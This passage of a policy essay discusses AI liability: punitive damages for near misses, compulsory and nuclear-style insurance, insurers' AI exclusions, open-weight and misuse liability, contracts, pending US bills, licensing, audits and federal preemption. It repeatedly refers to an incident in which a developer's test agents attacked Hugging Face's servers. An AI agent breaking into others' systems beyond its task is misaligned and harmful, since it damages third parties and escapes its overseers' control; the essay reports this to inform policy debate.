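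Large awards for near misses also give developers a reason to hide them. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A developer that expected to lose $9.5 billion might keep quiet, since California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million. Weil's proposal would probably need much heavier penalties for concealment, and perhaps smaller awards against developers that report themselves.

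### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance for risks that insurers will accept. He wants the requirement to begin when a developer first uses a model internally, or earlier, because the Hugging Face agents came from a test rather than a released product.

Insurance would ensure victims of a fairly large accident were paid. Shavell showed that insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes and set the premium accordingly. An insurer could ask to inspect a developer's monitoring before renewing the policy. Evaluators such as METR already look inside AI companies, but unlike an insurer, they do not lose money if they miss something.

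In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a scheme based on American nuclear insurance. Developers would be strictly liable for critical AI incidents up to a cap, and would have to insure themselves for that amount. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout expected insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients and press governments for stricter rules. For risks that no company could insure, he suggested that the government provide cover and charge fees based on surveys of experts, including some who work for the developers. In October a Congressional Internet Caucus panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act, according to Keith's *Panel* (2026).

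A fund shared among AI developers, like the one for reactors, might give them a stronger motive to check on rivals than reactor owners have, because there are far fewer developers. Suppose five developers split a $50 billion loss equally. If inspections halved a careless developer's yearly chance of causing such a loss, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, each of the others would save $5 million a year on average. The comparable saving for the owner of one reactor was about $8,000.

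But AI developers compete much more directly than most power stations, and would be very reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their training methods. They might need an independent inspectorate, as the nuclear industry has. The money for the fund might also be hard to collect, because after an AI catastrophe investors could abandon every developer at once, just as each one received a $10 billion bill.

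### What insurers cover now

Insurers have mostly been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form.

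Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by the same AI provider's error. House fires mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will receive in a year. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, one flaw can lead them all to file claims in the same week.

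By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But few policies contain one so far, and older policies that do not mention AI may still cover some of the harm it causes.

Some insurers now sell specialist AI policies, but these can leave out the most worrying cases. One kind covers only a named model used for its declared purpose, so it probably would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers. Another excludes "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, but Anthropic admits that even developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

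Developers have found little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Victims may go uncompensated if that money runs out, but the lack of insurance is not obviously bad for safety. A developer that pays claims from its own funds has more reason to prevent harm than one whose insurer pays without inspecting anything.

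In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic says its existing insurance may not be enough for claims arising from misuse, its models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns that a catastrophic incident would be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole industry, to cover.

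Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but the insurers' behaviour makes it more credible. Investors were nevertheless expected to value Anthropic at over $1 trillion, far more than the money at stake for any nuclear operator, so it could in principle pay for very large accidents. But most of that value comes from expected future profits, and the accident that made the company liable could also wipe it out.

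The market for AI insurance may improve. National Law Review compares AI with hacking, which ordinary policies once covered without mentioning it. Insurers then added exclusions and later developed specialist policies. That is a reasonable precedent for leaked data or a chatbot's bad advice, where insurers can learn what to charge from thousands of small claims, but they cannot learn to price a catastrophe that way.

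### Small developers and open models

Like the critics of Amodei's plan, Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) objects that regulation would protect the largest companies, which have the lawyers to handle 50 sets of state rules. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York largely answers this objection for safety laws. A similar exemption would work less well for compulsory insurance, because a small developer with a dangerous model is the one most likely to be unable to pay for an accident, and so would bear the smallest share of the harm it causes.

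Open-weight models are a harder problem. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or by modified versions of it, which the developer cannot monitor or withdraw. Many American companies would probably stop releasing their best models, while Chinese developers beyond the reach of American courts continued to release theirs. Having fewer open models would also hurt defenders against cyberattacks, such as Hugging Face, which used an open Chinese model to investigate the attack on its servers.

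But the developer decides whether to release the weights, and nobody can reverse a release. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, making the developer pay for the harm gives it a reason to check before releasing the weights. Five years of liability seems easier to justify for that danger than for hacking, where an open model also helps people repair their systems.

### Misuse by other people

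Developers also object to paying for crimes their customers commit. The panel that Keith describes agreed that responsibility is harder to assign when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several people have modified an open model. According to McCabe, companies make much the same argument.

The Rhode Island and New York bills would make a user who intended the harm pay for it. This seems fair, but a fraudster who can't be found won't pay, and the developer then has little reason to make fraud harder. The Future of Life Institute's bill is at the other extreme and would make a developer liable for a catastrophe even if a terrorist used the model to cause it.

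The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill announced in October 2026, takes a middle course on hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That is close to a negligence rule, so it brings back the question of what counts as reasonable. It may still be the best choice for misuse, because a developer can control how well it screens its customers but not how many criminals there are.

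### Lost innovation and the case for contracts

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, observes that many successful American technologies, including Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media, developed under limited liability, and argues that software has benefited most. Software companies sell their products "as-is", disclaim responsibility in their contracts and rarely lose lawsuits over physical harm.

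A good economic argument supports this worry. Suppose a new model is worth $10 billion to everyone who benefits from it, does $5 billion of harm and earns its developer $4 billion. Society is better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. A government could reward the benefit separately, through research grants or prizes, though in practice it might not.

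Two of Ball's examples are less encouraging for AI developers than they seem. Covid vaccine makers needed the medicines regulator's authorisation before selling their vaccines, and SpaceX needs a federal licence and liability insurance for its launches. In both cases the government reduced the threat of lawsuits but also inspected the technology beforehand. AI developers have faced only a very weak form of such inspection.

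Contracts have some advantages over lawsuits. A bank that buys an AI agent can bargain over who pays if it fails, and the two companies may know better than a jury which of them can prevent the failure more cheaply. But contracts work badly for users who cannot negotiate, and they do not help third parties like Hugging Face, which had no contract covering the test. Ball raises the same problem. He would defend ordinary software's protection from lawsuits, but he is unsure how much longer AI should have it.

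Even business customers may have little bargaining power. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause moves the loss to a company that did not train the model and cannot inspect the training. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cancel contracts that make others cover a developer's liability for a catastrophe. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further and make any unreasonable limit on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

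### Bills to extend or limit liability

Several proposals in Congress would fill gaps that the chatbot and Hugging Face cases exposed. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The product classification would settle OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. Liability would then usually fall on the developer, but a victim could still sue the deployer if the developer was bankrupt or abroad.

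Calling AI a product would not always make developers strictly liable, however. Hyperdimensional notes that since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has assessed design defects by weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence. A family might still have to show that a safer design was available. Courts can also let people sue a developer whose model is part of another company's product. Loughran and Jones report in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the judge in the Garcia case let the family pursue Google as the maker of a component.

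The AI Agent Accountability Act would address the problem of intent in computer-crime law. A company that knowingly ran an agent could be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage, even if nobody had told it to hack. Senator Chris Murphy, a sponsor, says executives could go to prison. That would punish the people who make decisions, which Boeing's corporate fines did not do, although prosecutors would still have to prove what those people knew. Representative Lori Trahan has also drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

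Other lawmakers want to protect developers. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits about the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

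Under the Illinois bill, as reported, a developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid paying for the worst harms. The liability cap for nuclear plants comes with near-strict liability and a shared fund, but the Illinois bill would require only reports in return for its protection. California already requires such reports from large developers without protecting them from liability. The best argument for the bill is that developers could publish more freely if they were less afraid of lawsuits, but that hardly requires removing liability for ordinary negligence.

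### Rules that apply before the harm

Having to pay damages afterwards cannot make a developer take full account of a catastrophe that would also destroy the developer, and in the most extreme cases no court would be left to award damages. Insurance has a similar limit, because an insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Punitive damages for near misses avoid this problem only if a near miss happens before the catastrophe.

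Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation works better than liability when injurers cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when injurers know more about the risks than a regulator does. Developers of advanced AI know much more than any government about how their models behave, but they are likely to escape some lawsuits and could not pay for the largest harms. This favours holding developers liable for the harms they can pay for and requiring precautions against the rest.

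Licensing is the strongest version of this, since a regulator can refuse permission no matter how much money a developer has. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. One official compared the rule to drug approval. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

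Licensing could prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if it covered training and internal tests as well as releases, which would slow down a lot of harmless work. A regulator with too few experts might also rely on the developers' own staff, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

Outside audits would require less from the government. An earlier version of SB 53 would have mandated them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the legislature removed the requirement. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make large developers hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. An auditor with that access could discover that nobody was monitoring a dangerous test. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, so a strict auditor might lose its client.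 The government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by making it easy to revoke the licence of any that missed obvious failures.

Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of these rules, and the others work better with it. Insurers need a record of accidents to set premiums, and courts would need to know how often near misses occur to calculate Weil's punitive damages. California's reports are confidential, so they will not help much with either. An agency could instead share the details with insurers and auditors without making security weaknesses public.

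### Whether federal law will override the states

Most of the American laws in force come from states, and the federal government has spent a year trying to limit them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the administration has no power to cancel state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

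Technology companies would prefer a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry association, said in December that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

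The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, so victims could presumably still sue for negligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require more incident reporting. This federal minimum would give companies less uniformity than they want, but a state that considered a $1 million fine too low could set a higher one.

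Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the revised bill's chances. But Trahan's Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, and the president has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on AI.
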